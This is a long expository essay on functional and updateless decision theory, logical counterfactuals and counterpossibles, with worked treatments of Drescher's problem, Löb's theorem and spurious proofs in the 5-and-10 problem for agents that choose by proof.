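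Some recent defences give up the claim that paying is rational at the time. The agent makes a single general resolution to act in any situation as it would have been best to have committed herself to act. When the coin lands tails, she pays out of loyalty to that resolution, as someone might keep a promise that has become inconvenient. This account does not imply that her payment affects another world or the past, and it gives the same advice as UDT for future problems. But it concedes the objection, since the payment does her no good when she makes it. It also works only if she can keep the resolution. If she would abandon it on seeing a bomb, a good predictor will have foreseen that, and she will never have had the benefit of the policy.

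The remaining defence is about what the agent values. In Wei Dai's formulation, her preferences cover how each of many possible programs runs. The probabilities in the calculation can then measure both how likely she thinks each program is to be real and how much she cares about it. On this reading, the payer knows how the coin landed but still cares about what happens on heads. If all the possible worlds exist, as in the multiverse theory that Wei Dai recommends as a default, someone really does receive the $10,000. A person who cares only about her own future in the world she is in doesn't have this reason to pay, and the formula can't provide one.

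## Supposing that one's own procedure had a different output

A deterministic program has only one output on a given input. If two copies of such a program play the twin prisoner's dilemma and the program returns "cooperate", then the statement that it returns "defect" on that input is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. A causal theorist can imagine an act that did not happen by imagining a different past or a small breach of the laws of nature, but neither would change what the program returns. FDT nevertheless has the agent compare her options by supposing that her procedure returns each of them, even though only one of these suppositions is possible.

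### FDT's formula and the two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as a procedure with three inputs. P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph of how changing one variable would affect the others. With V for the value of the outcome, the rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

On the left of the formula, FDT is the procedure the agent is running, and on the right it is a variable in her graph that stands for that procedure's output. The do-operator sets this variable to a and follows the arrows that lead from it. CDT's formula has the same form, with the physical act in place of the variable. As loops points out, Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they would rather set the whole policy than a single output. But a fixed procedure also has only one policy, so the supposition is still impossible.

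In the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows lead from the variable to both prisoners' acts. If it is set to "cooperate", both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. If it is set to "defect", both defect and get $1,000 each. The formula therefore returns "cooperate". Without the arrow to the twin's act, it would return "defect", because the variable's value would not affect what the twin does.

Yudkowsky and Soares justify that arrow with the idea of *subjunctive dependence*. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but someone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too. The possibility that a cosmic ray upsets one calculator weakens the dependence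 but doesn't remove it. The calculators don't need a shared history, since two civilisations that had never met could each build a machine that adds correctly.

The twins are like the two calculators, and so are the agent and Newcomb's predictor if the predictor uses an accurate model of how she decides, whether in his head, on paper or in a simulation. The lesion in the smoking case is different because it does not make predictions.

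### Which processes compute the same function

William MacAskill, who devised the case of the box with the bomb, objects that no fact determines which physical processes compute the same function. A foreign calculator might be just like ours, except that it prints a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omits it wherever ours does. If people there use the sign for negative numbers, as we do, the calculator computes a different function from ours, because it works out each sum and then reverses the sign. If they use it for positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function in another notation. The machine is physically the same in both cases, so MacAskill concludes that a physical process computes a particular function only under an interpretation of its inputs and outputs. If he is right, the agent has no objective list of what would change along with her procedure's output.

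This example is a weaker objection to FDT than it seems. Whatever the minus sign means, someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 equals 7337 should expect our calculator to show 7337 and the foreign one to show −7337. FDT requires an account of how the twin's behaviour would vary with the agent's output, and that account can allow for a difference in notation.

However, this reply assumes that the notation is simple. Under a complicated enough interpretation, the changing temperature of a rock could count as a run of the agent's decision procedure. Defenders of FDT answer that other views also need a fact about which physical systems carry out which computations. Anyone who thinks that having a mind consists in carrying out certain computations must explain why a brain carries them out and a rock does not, and anyone who asks how many copies of herself there are must do the same. This is a good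 answer to critics who accept the computational view of the mind. Other critics can say that a theory of choice is better off without this extra indeterminacy, even if some indeterminacy is unavoidable elsewhere.

The objection is stronger for things that resemble the agent's procedure only slightly. Suppose that a gene inclines people to take one box and also, by some chemical route, puts the million in the opaque box. FDT treats this gene like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person tests for the gene and puts the million in if he finds it. MacAskill expects a supporter of FDT to say that the agent should now take one box, because someone has predicted her choice, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter so much. A supporter could answer that testing for a gene does not reproduce any of the agent's reasoning, so she should take both boxes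 in either case. But then we need to know how much of her reasoning a predictor must reproduce before she should take account of him in choosing, and the definition of subjunctive dependence does not specify this. The case of perfect twins avoids this problem, though not the impossibility of supposing another output.

### When every conditional is true

On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the nearest possible worlds in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it counts as true whatever B is. Philosophers call such conditionals *counterpossibles*. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of the claims "if whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do". If whales could not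 have been fish, the standard account makes both claims true, even though they seem to conflict.

If an agent's procedure in fact returns "cooperate", then on this account it is true that if the procedure returned "defect", each twin would get $1,000. It is also true that if it returned "defect", each would get a billion dollars, and that if it returned "defect", each would get nothing. The agent needs a single figure for defecting to compare with the $1,000,000 for cooperating, but the account allows any figure.

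Some philosophers therefore add *impossible worlds*, where impossible things are true, and look for the nearest one where A holds. Kocurek lists several such theories in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts, as Yudkowsky and Soares do informally.

Impossible worlds help FDT only if the nearest one is a world where the procedure returns "defect" wherever it runs, so that both twins defect. In another impossible world, the procedure returns "defect" in the agent's room and "cooperate" in the twin's. This second world contains an additional contradiction, since one function has two values for the same input, but it matches the actual world better because the twin still cooperates, as she actually does. We could stipulate that mathematics stays uniform across rooms, but that amounts to drawing the arrow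 from the function to both acts, and the theory of impossible worlds was supposed to justify that arrow.

Kocurek also considers Schwarz's worry that an agent who supposes an impossibility may be unable to have coherent probabilities. If she supposes "A and not A" and gives it a probability of 1, then A and "not A" must each have a probability of 1, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. But the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, not 2.

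Kocurek answers by distinguishing the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. Within her supposition, the agent may accept both A and the sentence she writes as "not A". The theorist describes her using an ordinary "not", so in any given scenario A either holds or fails to hold, but never both. The probabilities then add up to 1 in the theorist's terms, even though the agent accepts a contradiction in her own. This removes the formal objection, but it doesn't determine which consequences she should expect from a supposition.

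Kocurek suggests that someone who supposes an impossibility reinterprets the words she uses to state it. To ask what would follow if a function had another value, she considers readings of the function's name on which it has that value, pairs each reading with a way the world might be, and checks what holds in those pairs. This account doesn't need worlds in which mathematics is different. But Kocurek admits that a complete theory would have to explain why people use only a few of the many possible readings. For the twins, we would need a reason to pair the new reading of "my procedure" with a world in which the other prisoner defects.

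Kocurek doubts that any one ranking of worlds or any one graph suits every problem, and mentions that artificial agents might learn which ones earn them the most utility in typical situations. This proposal is practical, but it raises the disagreement about riches again. Agents who draw the arrow between twins earn more than agents who don't, but a causal theorist will deny that this makes their choice rational.

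### Supposing that one were another kind of agent

Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks that most agents can use a version of FDT that avoids counterpossibles. The idea relies on an ambiguity. Suppose that the winning number in a raffle is 7. In one sense the winning number could not have been even, because 7 could not have been even. In another sense it could, because a different number could have won. Likewise, the function that describes how an agent decides could not have returned a different output, but a different function could have described her. If "my procedure" means "whatever procedure I have", then "my procedure returns 'defect'" could have been true.

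In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also prefers a contingent supposition about what kind of agent one is. In Newcomb's problem, the agent supposes that she is the kind who takes one box. The predictor would have studied such an agent and filled the opaque box, so she should take one box. Kocurek says that this reading also preserves FDT's advice to smoke in the lesion case and to stay in Damascus when Death is coming.

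An agent cannot use it if she is sure which function she runs and would remain sure whatever she supposed it to return. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*. In symbols, let f be the function that her procedure actually is, and write P(· || A) for her probabilities on the supposition that A. The condition is then

P(my procedure is f || my procedure returns a) = P(my procedure is f || f returns a) = 1

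Few people satisfy this condition, because few know how they decide. Kocurek imagines some exceptions. One is a person who has learned her procedure from years of therapy or from brain scans. Another is a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more likely exception, and researchers developed FDT with such agents in mind.

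The twin prisoner's dilemma, which Kocurek does not list among the cases, is harder for this approach. The predictor examined the agent, so he would have found something different if she had been a different kind of agent, but nobody examined her to produce the twin's decision. If she supposes that she herself is a defector and changes as little else as possible, the twin still cooperates, and defecting is worth $1,001,000. To get the usual verdict, she has to suppose that she and her twin are both the kind of agent who defects. She can suppose that too, but doing so builds the link between the twins into the option, and she needs a reason to choose this supposition over the one about herself alone.

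### Supposing that one's source code were different

Jessica Taylor's 2020 post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that can read its own code. The robot learns that its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed and finds that A returns X. The robot still wants to say that it could have done Y, which seems to require a world in which A returns Y. A supposition like this, that a fixed program has a different output, is called a *logical counterfactual*.

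Taylor prefers the alternative that the robot is mistaken about what it would have seen. A program can have only one policy. If the robot had done Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, say B, which it would have read when it looked at its code. What it reads therefore depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading. Nothing in this scenario is logically impossible. The drawback is that the supposed change extends into the past, because the programmers must have written B. Taylor accepts this and expects that tracing the change back would end at different initial conditions, laws of physics or chance events.

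Let the robot be one of two prisoners from the same production run, both with code A, and suppose that A cooperates. If the robot had defected, its code would have been B. If the programmers had written B, they would presumably have installed it in both robots, and each would get $1,000. But a fault in one robot's memory could also have changed A into B, and then the twin would still run A and cooperate. With q for the probability that the twin's code would have been different as well, defecting is worth

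q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q

If q is above 0.001, this is less than the $1,000,000 from cooperating. So the robot should cooperate unless it thinks that a change in its own code would almost certainly have left the twin's code unchanged.

A commenter on the post suggests choosing a B that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This works neatly for a single robot, but for the twins the verdict depends on where the edit is made. Editing one robot's memory makes q zero and favours defecting, while editing the master copy makes q one and favours cooperating. Taylor agrees that the alternative program is underdetermined but thinks this makes no difference in most decision problems.

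Another commenter raises a problem that recalls the charge of wishful thinking. A robot repeatedly chooses between going left, which has always paid 10, and going right, which pays 5. To consider going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite that experience. Worlds that produce such strange programs may be strange in other ways, and in some of them going right may pay 100. The robot might then give up money by sometimes going right, because having that habit would be good news, since some robots that have it live in very lucky worlds. The commenter loosely estimates that if a tenth of those strange worlds are lucky enough, the robot may never settle into going left more than about 90% of the time.

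Taylor replies that the rival supposition is even stranger. It is hard to imagine a program that only ever maximises its winnings going right when it faces this choice, and much easier to imagine that the robot has some other program. Taylor grants that this makes the problem resemble the smoking lesion, and expects the approach to have a lot in common with EDT. Taylor seems right about which world is easier to imagine, but the robot needs to know how much it would win by going right here, and it learns less about that the more its supposition changes the rest of the world.

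### Doing without a fact about what would have happened

Taylor's other alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. There is only what she does and what she then observes. Before she acts, she doesn't know what she will do, so several possibilities still seem open to her. She can look for conditionals of the form "if I do this, then that follows", which are false only when the first part is true and the second is false. She then picks the act with the best guaranteed result.

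A prisoner who knows that her twin runs the same code can establish two conditionals without knowing what the code returns. If she cooperates, they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she defects, they both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. She doesn't need to consider impossible worlds or have a theory of which processes depend on which, beyond knowing that the two outputs match.

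The conditionals are useful only while she does not know her choice. Once she knows that she cooperates, "if I defect, I get a billion dollars" is also true, because its first part is false. (Agents that reason by proof can run into this problem before they act.) An onlooker who has already run her code therefore cannot use these conditionals to say that she chose well. Taylor calls this a kind of relativism and gives it as a reason to prefer the view on which her code would have been different.

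A commenter thinks a nonrealist should instead use conditional probabilities, asking how likely each result is given the act. This is a version of EDT that covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones. It gives the right answer in the twin case but gives up FDT's attempt to distinguish correlations that matter from those that do not.

### Reading logical causes off independence

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to keep that distinction. It starts from the idea that some logical facts are upstream of others, much as causes are upstream of effects, and that we can find the direction the way we do for physical causes, by looking at which facts are independent of each other given other facts.

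In the twins example, before the agent works anything out, she doesn't know what her procedure returns, what she will do or what her twin will do. Her probabilities treat the two acts as correlated, but given the procedure's output, learning one act wouldn't change her probabilities for the other. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from the output to both acts, but it also fits a chain from her act to the output to her twin's act, or the same chain in reverse.

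She can rule out the chains by bringing in more facts. Suppose that a cosmic ray sometimes reverses her act. Whether a ray strikes is independent of what the procedure returns, but the two become related once she knows her act. If she defected although the procedure returned "cooperate", for example, a ray must have struck. This pattern occurs only if both the ray and the output are upstream of her act. A ray that strikes the twin would show the same about the twin's act. The post's argument depends on real graphs usually having enough of this detail for independence to reveal the direction of the arrows.

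If the agent already knows all the facts, each has a probability of 0 or 1, and the method has no correlations to work with. She therefore needs a way to return to a state in which she did not know them. The post suggests using the earlier probabilities of a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Another suggestion, which does not require such a state, is to treat two facts as related if a proof of one would help someone write a proof of the other.

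Given a graph, the do-operator still needs a definition. In physical cases, the agent can set her act and keep everything she has observed, because the effects of her act lie in the future. In a logical graph, she may already have observed something downstream of her choice. Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, sees that she is in town before she decides whether to pay the driver. The post sets out four versions of the operator, which differ in whether the agent cuts the arrows leading into her choice and whether she forgets the facts downstream of it:

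| | Keeps what she knows downstream | Forgets what she knows downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into her choice | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays |
| Leaves those arrows in place | Refuses to pay (this is ordinary EDT) | Pays |

The twin prisoner's dilemma does not help choose among these, since a prisoner who has observed nothing downstream of her choice cooperates under all four. Like EDT, FDT double-counts evidence in the Sleeping Beauty bets unless the agent gives up an update there, because it attributes the acts of many agents to one choice.

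The post describes a case in which reasoning from logical causes and reasoning from evidence recommend different actions. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not upstream of her death. EDT recommends burning it, since the proof guarantees that if she does, she will not die soon. If she instead cuts the arrows into her choice and forgets only what is downstream of it, burning the money doesn't benefit her, so she keeps it. But to evaluate one of her options, she then has to imagine a result that her proof excludes, so this version of FDT still involves impossible suppositions.

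*Operationalizing FDT* leaves one step of its best formulation to intuition and acknowledges that a proper definition would remove that step. It still makes progress, because an agent can derive the arrows in her graph from her probabilities instead of assuming them. But the arrows depend on which state of ignorance she returns to, so two agents who return to different states could draw different graphs for the same problem.

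### Do the required counterfactuals exist?

In October 2026 Taylor, writing as jessicata, argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the logical counterfactuals about programs that this work seeks do not exist. Because FDT needs them, Taylor argues, it is ill-defined. The argument applies to the formula given above, not to UDT or to evidential theories that cover logical facts. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the structure of subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT, but elsewhere describe the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Taylor argues that the problem is philosophical as well as hard.

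The argument uses a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The theory is consistent and can prove what any halting program returns. So if a decision procedure returns "cooperate", the theory proves that it does. The theory also proves that a program never has two outputs on one input, so adding the axiom "the procedure returns 'defect'" produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The standard account of counterfactuals leads to the same result, but here we can state exactly what the agent knows and what her supposition contradicts.

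A defender of FDT could deny that it needs these counterfactuals. The agent could instead suppose that she has a different procedure, as Kocurek and Schwarz suggest, which is not impossible. But this changes the formula Taylor criticises, and it leads twins to cooperate only with an extra assumption about how their procedures vary together.

The more direct response is that the counterfactuals do exist. An inconsistent set of axioms proves everything, but an agent need not accept everything that follows from her supposition. She can set one variable in a graph and follow only the arrows that lead from it. Yudkowsky and Soares's procedure takes the graph, G, as an input, so its formula has a definite value once someone supplies G. CDT also needs someone to supply a causal graph, and nobody calls it ill-defined for that reason.

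The comparison with CDT is only partly convincing, because experiments can correct a causal graph. A doctor who believes that a drug lowers blood pressure can test this by giving it to some patients and not to others, but no experiment can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337. We therefore need some other basis for choosing between a graph in which the twin's output follows the agent's and one in which it doesn't. The best candidate so far is the pattern of independence in the agent's beliefs before she has worked out the answer. If a defender relies on that, logical counterfactuals exist only relative to a state of ignorance, and Taylor is right that there is no further fact about what would be true if the program returned something else. That may be enough for an agent who has to choose now, but it ties the theory so closely to her beliefs that its supporters cannot easily claim that it, unlike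 EDT, tracks what really depends on her choice.

### What could show such a claim false

*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) is a short story about how anyone could settle a disagreement over what a deterministic robot would have brought about. A robot called SophistBot runs a pizzeria in the asteroid belt and guarantees the shortest possible delivery route. A pizza takes an hour to arrive, and the customer sues, claiming that another route would have taken 15 minutes. SophistBot says that the other route would have taken six hours, and that since nobody took it, this is a matter of opinion.

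Delivery robots launch their pizzas along predictable paths. The customer runs two simulations with the same map of the asteroids but different launch velocities, and they show that one route takes 15 minutes and the other an hour. SophistBot objects that these simulations leave out the station. It argues that a complete simulation would include its own program, which chose the long route, so no accurate simulation could show a launch on the short one. The judge accepts the customer's evidence because every robot in the business plans its deliveries that way. Another robot later explains that when a robot tries to plan with the complete simulation, the simulated robot starts a simulation of its own, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

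We can show that a counterfactual about a deterministic robot is false by using a model that leaves out how the robot chooses and treats its choice as a free variable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks determinism makes all such claims empty. It also suggests why a model that includes how the robot chooses is less useful for planning, since it already contains the decision the planner is trying to make.

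The same method does not settle the twin prisoner's dilemma. A model that leaves out how the prisoners choose has one free setting for each prisoner. It correctly gives the outcome of each pair of choices, but it cannot show whether changing one setting should change the other. Including that link requires putting the shared program back into the model, and then the program can do only one thing.

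In December the same writer applied the point to two identical robots in *One David Lewis defects on another* (2026). A robot that reasons as Lewis did has defected against its copy. The writer tells it that this was a mistake, because if it had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too. The robot answers that the other defected and would have done so regardless. The writer and the robot agree about everything that happened and disagree only about a counterfactual. The writer says this kind of disagreement can't be resolved the way a disagreement about a fact can. Imagining the robot losing money gives the writer the confidence to contradict Lewis.

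If an engineer reached into one cell and forced that robot to cooperate, the other would still defect, as the robot said. If the engineer instead changed the program before the factory copied it, both robots would cooperate, as the writer said. Both sides can accept these results and still disagree about which experiment shows what a robot's own choice would achieve, and a robot that is choosing performs neither experiment on itself.

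## The inference that whatever one chooses must be best

Taylor's nonrealist prisoner chooses by establishing conditionals such as "if I defect, we both defect". This works while she knows nothing about what she will choose. But a good decision-maker usually knows at least that she chooses well. If she supposes that she takes a poor option, she can infer from this that it is the best one, because otherwise she wouldn't have taken it.

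The inference that whatever one chooses must be best looks like wishful thinking, but it is a different error from the one critics find in EDT. Any agent that reasons about its own output is at risk of making it. An agent that relies on proofs can even make its bad reason for acting true by acting on it.

### Drescher's problem

Gary Drescher described the problem to other LessWrong writers in 2009. An agent can take any of several actions, A1, A2 and so on, each worth the number in its name. The agent has worked out that A7 is worth 7. It then supposes that it takes A6. It knows that it maximises utility and that an action worth 7 is available, so it infers that A6 must be worth at least 7, even though A6 is worth only 6.

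The inference is valid, but its assumptions conflict, because an agent that always maximises utility cannot take A6 if the payoffs are as described. To find out what A6 is worth, the agent should keep the payoffs and drop the assumption that it maximises utility. Drescher's agent instead keeps that assumption and drops the payoffs. Drescher used the case to show that anyone who reasons about unchosen actions needs a rule for what to hold fixed.

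Drescher suggested that the agent choose this rule by its results. The agent would ignore whichever facts it got the best results by ignoring, and repeat the test until its answer stopped changing. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the answer depends on how the agent judges results to begin with. An agent that starts out as a causal decision theorist at 7 a.m. will decide to take account of its predictors only where its program physically affects them after 7 a.m., and repeating the test will confirm that decision. Drescher agreed that the proposal was too simple.

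Yudkowsky's own solution came from timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The agent sets its output to A6 and cuts the output off from everything that would normally determine it, including its own comparison of the actions. It can still work out the consequences of A6, but it can no longer infer anything about why it chose A6. Yudkowsky compares this with two conditionals about the Kennedy assassination. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did, but we don't usually think that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not. Similarly, someone who has lost her memory and hears from a reliable source that she took A6 should conclude that she rated it above A7, but someone who is still choosing should not.

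Wei Dai answered that UDT never draws the inference, because its instructions don't include that step. To evaluate A6, it takes the program that describes the world, replaces the call to itself with "A6", and computes a value of 6. Wei Dai conceded that this assumes the theory's unspecified "mathematical intuition" works by substitution. Yudkowsky thought substitution might be enough for an agent that could run the rest of the world as a program. An agent inside the world can't do that, because its own unfinished computation affects its surroundings.

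Wei Dai later argued that the agent sometimes *should* suppose that A6 is better than A7. If a very similar agent is about to face the same choice, an agent that supposes it takes A6 should predict that the other will too. The supposition does no harm if the agent discards it before evaluating the predicted results. Vladimir Nesov advised considering what the world with A6 would be like without assuming that this world exists. Only the action the agent really takes has to be the best one, so considering A6 doesn't imply that A6 is best.

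All three replies prevent conclusions the agent reaches inside a supposition from affecting its estimate of the payoff. Another commenter thought this needed no special rule, since someone who simulates a piece of paper with "1+1=3" written on it does not come to believe that 1+1=3. Yudkowsky wanted exact rules about which inferences the agent may draw. That seems right, because an agent that uses ordinary logic can draw every inference that follows from what it supposes.

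### Agents that choose by proof

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent and the world are both deterministic programs, and the world program runs the agent as a part of itself. Write A for the agent's output and U for the utility that the world program returns. The agent can read the code of both programs. For each action a, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form

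A = a → U = u

and then takes the action with the highest proved u. The arrow stands for the "if ... then" of ordinary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Because the agent evaluates its own output wherever it occurs in the world, this became known as proof-based UDT.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world program runs the agent once to fill the opaque box and again to see what it takes. The agent can easily prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. It doesn't need a graph that connects its choice to the prediction. If the predictor used a copy of the agent written in different code, the agent could make the connection by proving that the two programs return the same output.

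All these conditionals have a false "if" clause except the one about the action the agent takes. cousin_it argued that this is harmless. Suppose the agent could prove that it would not take some action. It could then also prove that the action yields a billion dollars, since a false statement implies anything. It would therefore take the action, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, the agent cannot prove that it would not take some action.

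The argument shows that the conditional about the action the agent takes must be correct, but not that the agent's estimate for a rejected action matches what that action would have yielded. A commenter made this point about a similar agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent is 99% confident that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5. It takes action 2. Both conditionals are then true, but the one about action 1 is true only because the agent did not take that action. cousin_it replied that a source of such judgements could be completely truthful and still be "evil".

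### Löb's theorem

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that proofs can mislead an agent in the same way. The explanation depends on a theorem about what a formal system can prove about itself.

A proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) is a finite list of statements. Each is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the list. Kurt Gödel showed how to code such lists as numbers, so "There is a proof of P" becomes a statement about numbers, which PA can express. Logicians write this statement as □P.

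PA proves only true statements, so one might expect it to prove □P → P for every P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only when it can prove P anyway:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

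Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P, and suppose that L is provable. PA then proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, because a proof of L can be checked in PA. So PA proves P, and by the assumption P is true. Therefore, if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves L. It then also proves that L is provable, and therefore proves P.

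The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduces an exposition of Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The theorem also applies outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy its conditions once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem every statement follows and the logic is inconsistent. Replacing "the agent has proved" with "the agent knows" therefore does not avoid the problem.

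### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. In the informal version of this problem, the agent makes Drescher's inference: "I take whatever is worth most, so if I took the $5, it would have to be worth more than the $10." *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version for an agent that chooses by proof.

The world program pays the agent the amount it takes, so U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "A = 5 → U = x, and A = 10 → U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

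Let S be the statement "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0". Whether S is true depends on what the agent does:

| Statement | If the agent takes $5 | If the agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 5 → U = 5 | True | True, because A = 5 is false |
| A = 10 → U = 10 | True, because A = 10 is false | True |
| A = 10 → U = 0 | True, because A = 10 is false | False |
| S | True | False |

The derivation runs as follows:

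1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The agent's search then finds this proof, or another proof that rates $5 above $10.
3. Either way, the agent takes $5.
4. The world pays $5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
5. "A = 10" is false, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true.
6. Both halves of S are true, so S is true.
7. Lines 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the two programs. PA can carry out the same reasoning, so it proves □S → S.
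8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
9. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes $5.

This is a spurious counterfactual. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, and that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Each step of the argument is valid, though it seems circular, and the agent ends up with no false beliefs, so further thought won't correct the error. An agent with less time might have given up before it found the proof, and would then have taken the $10 by default.

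Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent with a person who knows that she will take the $10. If she tries to imagine taking the $5, she may conclude that she would have to be blind to take it. This prediction is absurd, but it concerns the worse option, so she still takes the $10. The agent's absurd prediction concerns the better option, and the agent has no other estimate that could reveal the loss.

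Some uncertainty about the situation may not prevent this inference. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the agent is 95% sure it faces this problem, the same reasoning can apply within that 95%.

### Proof length and search order

The derivation assumes that the agent searches long enough. If it considers only proofs up to some length, S could be provable without the agent finding a proof, and line 2 would not follow. In that case, the derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and a high enough limit. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) avoids this complication by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves any given statement.

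The agent above is also biased, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge, because it takes $10 by default and looks only for reasons to take $5. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what each action yields, starting with the shortest. It would quickly prove that $5 yields 5 and $10 yields 10, so it would take the $10.

This protection depends on the world program being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) imagines that the program runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A non-spurious proof that the better action yields 10 has to work through the calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it relies on the agent never taking that action and can skip the calculation.

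The main example in cousin_it's post is an agent that receives proofs from a separate program. The agent checks each proof and takes whatever action a valid proof shows to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10, but the program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program will find it and the agent will take action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. Nesov called the program's exclusion of honest proofs "motivated skepticism" and observed that such a program could get the agent to take any action, even though the agent checks every proof, because the proofs are valid.

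A fixed search order can cause the same trouble without any such bias. For each action, Benson-Tilsen's agent works through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it also proves every payoff for that action, so the agent records whichever comes first on the list. Otherwise the agent records the true payoff. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff comes first on each list.

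In the 5-and-10 problem, with ties going to $10, the results include these:

| First payoff tried for $5 | First payoff tried for $10 | Payoffs recorded for $5 and $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 and 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 10 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 and 10 | $10 |

To see how the agent goes wrong in the first row, suppose that PA proves A ≠ 10. The agent then records 0 for $10 and 5 for $5, so it takes $5, and A ≠ 10 is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove A ≠ 10. In the second row, the same kind of argument proves A ≠ 5, and the agent correctly takes $10, but partly because of a spurious proof that $5 is worthless. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent takes $5 whenever the first payoff it tries for $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for $5.

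The agent must also know its own search order. PA must prove that the agent finds the proof that $10 yields 0 before any proof that $10 yields something else. Otherwise, the existence of the proof doesn't imply that the agent will act on it. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always be available. If they were, the agent could prove by the same argument that it takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

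Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a version of proof-based UDT that searches for proofs in a safer order. The agent starts with the best possible outcome and takes the first action that PA proves leads to it. If there is none, it moves to the next best outcome. Suppose a twin prisoner's dilemma pays 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for being exploited. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

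A proof that this agent will not take some action can't make the action look bad, because it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome of all. The agent would then have to take that action, which would contradict the proof, or take another action that PA proves to lead to the best outcome. Either way, a spurious proof cannot make it settle for less than it could provably get. (Nesov's chicken rule, which has an agent immediately take any action that it proves it will not take, relies on a similar contradiction.)

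The safeguard fails when the same procedure evaluates a different agent's options. Suppose a program always returns Low, although High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program does not return Medium. It therefore also proves that if the program returned Medium, it would get 3, because a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best action. This mistake does not depend on Löb's theorem, and it does not lead to a contradiction, because the program returns Low whatever the procedure recommends.

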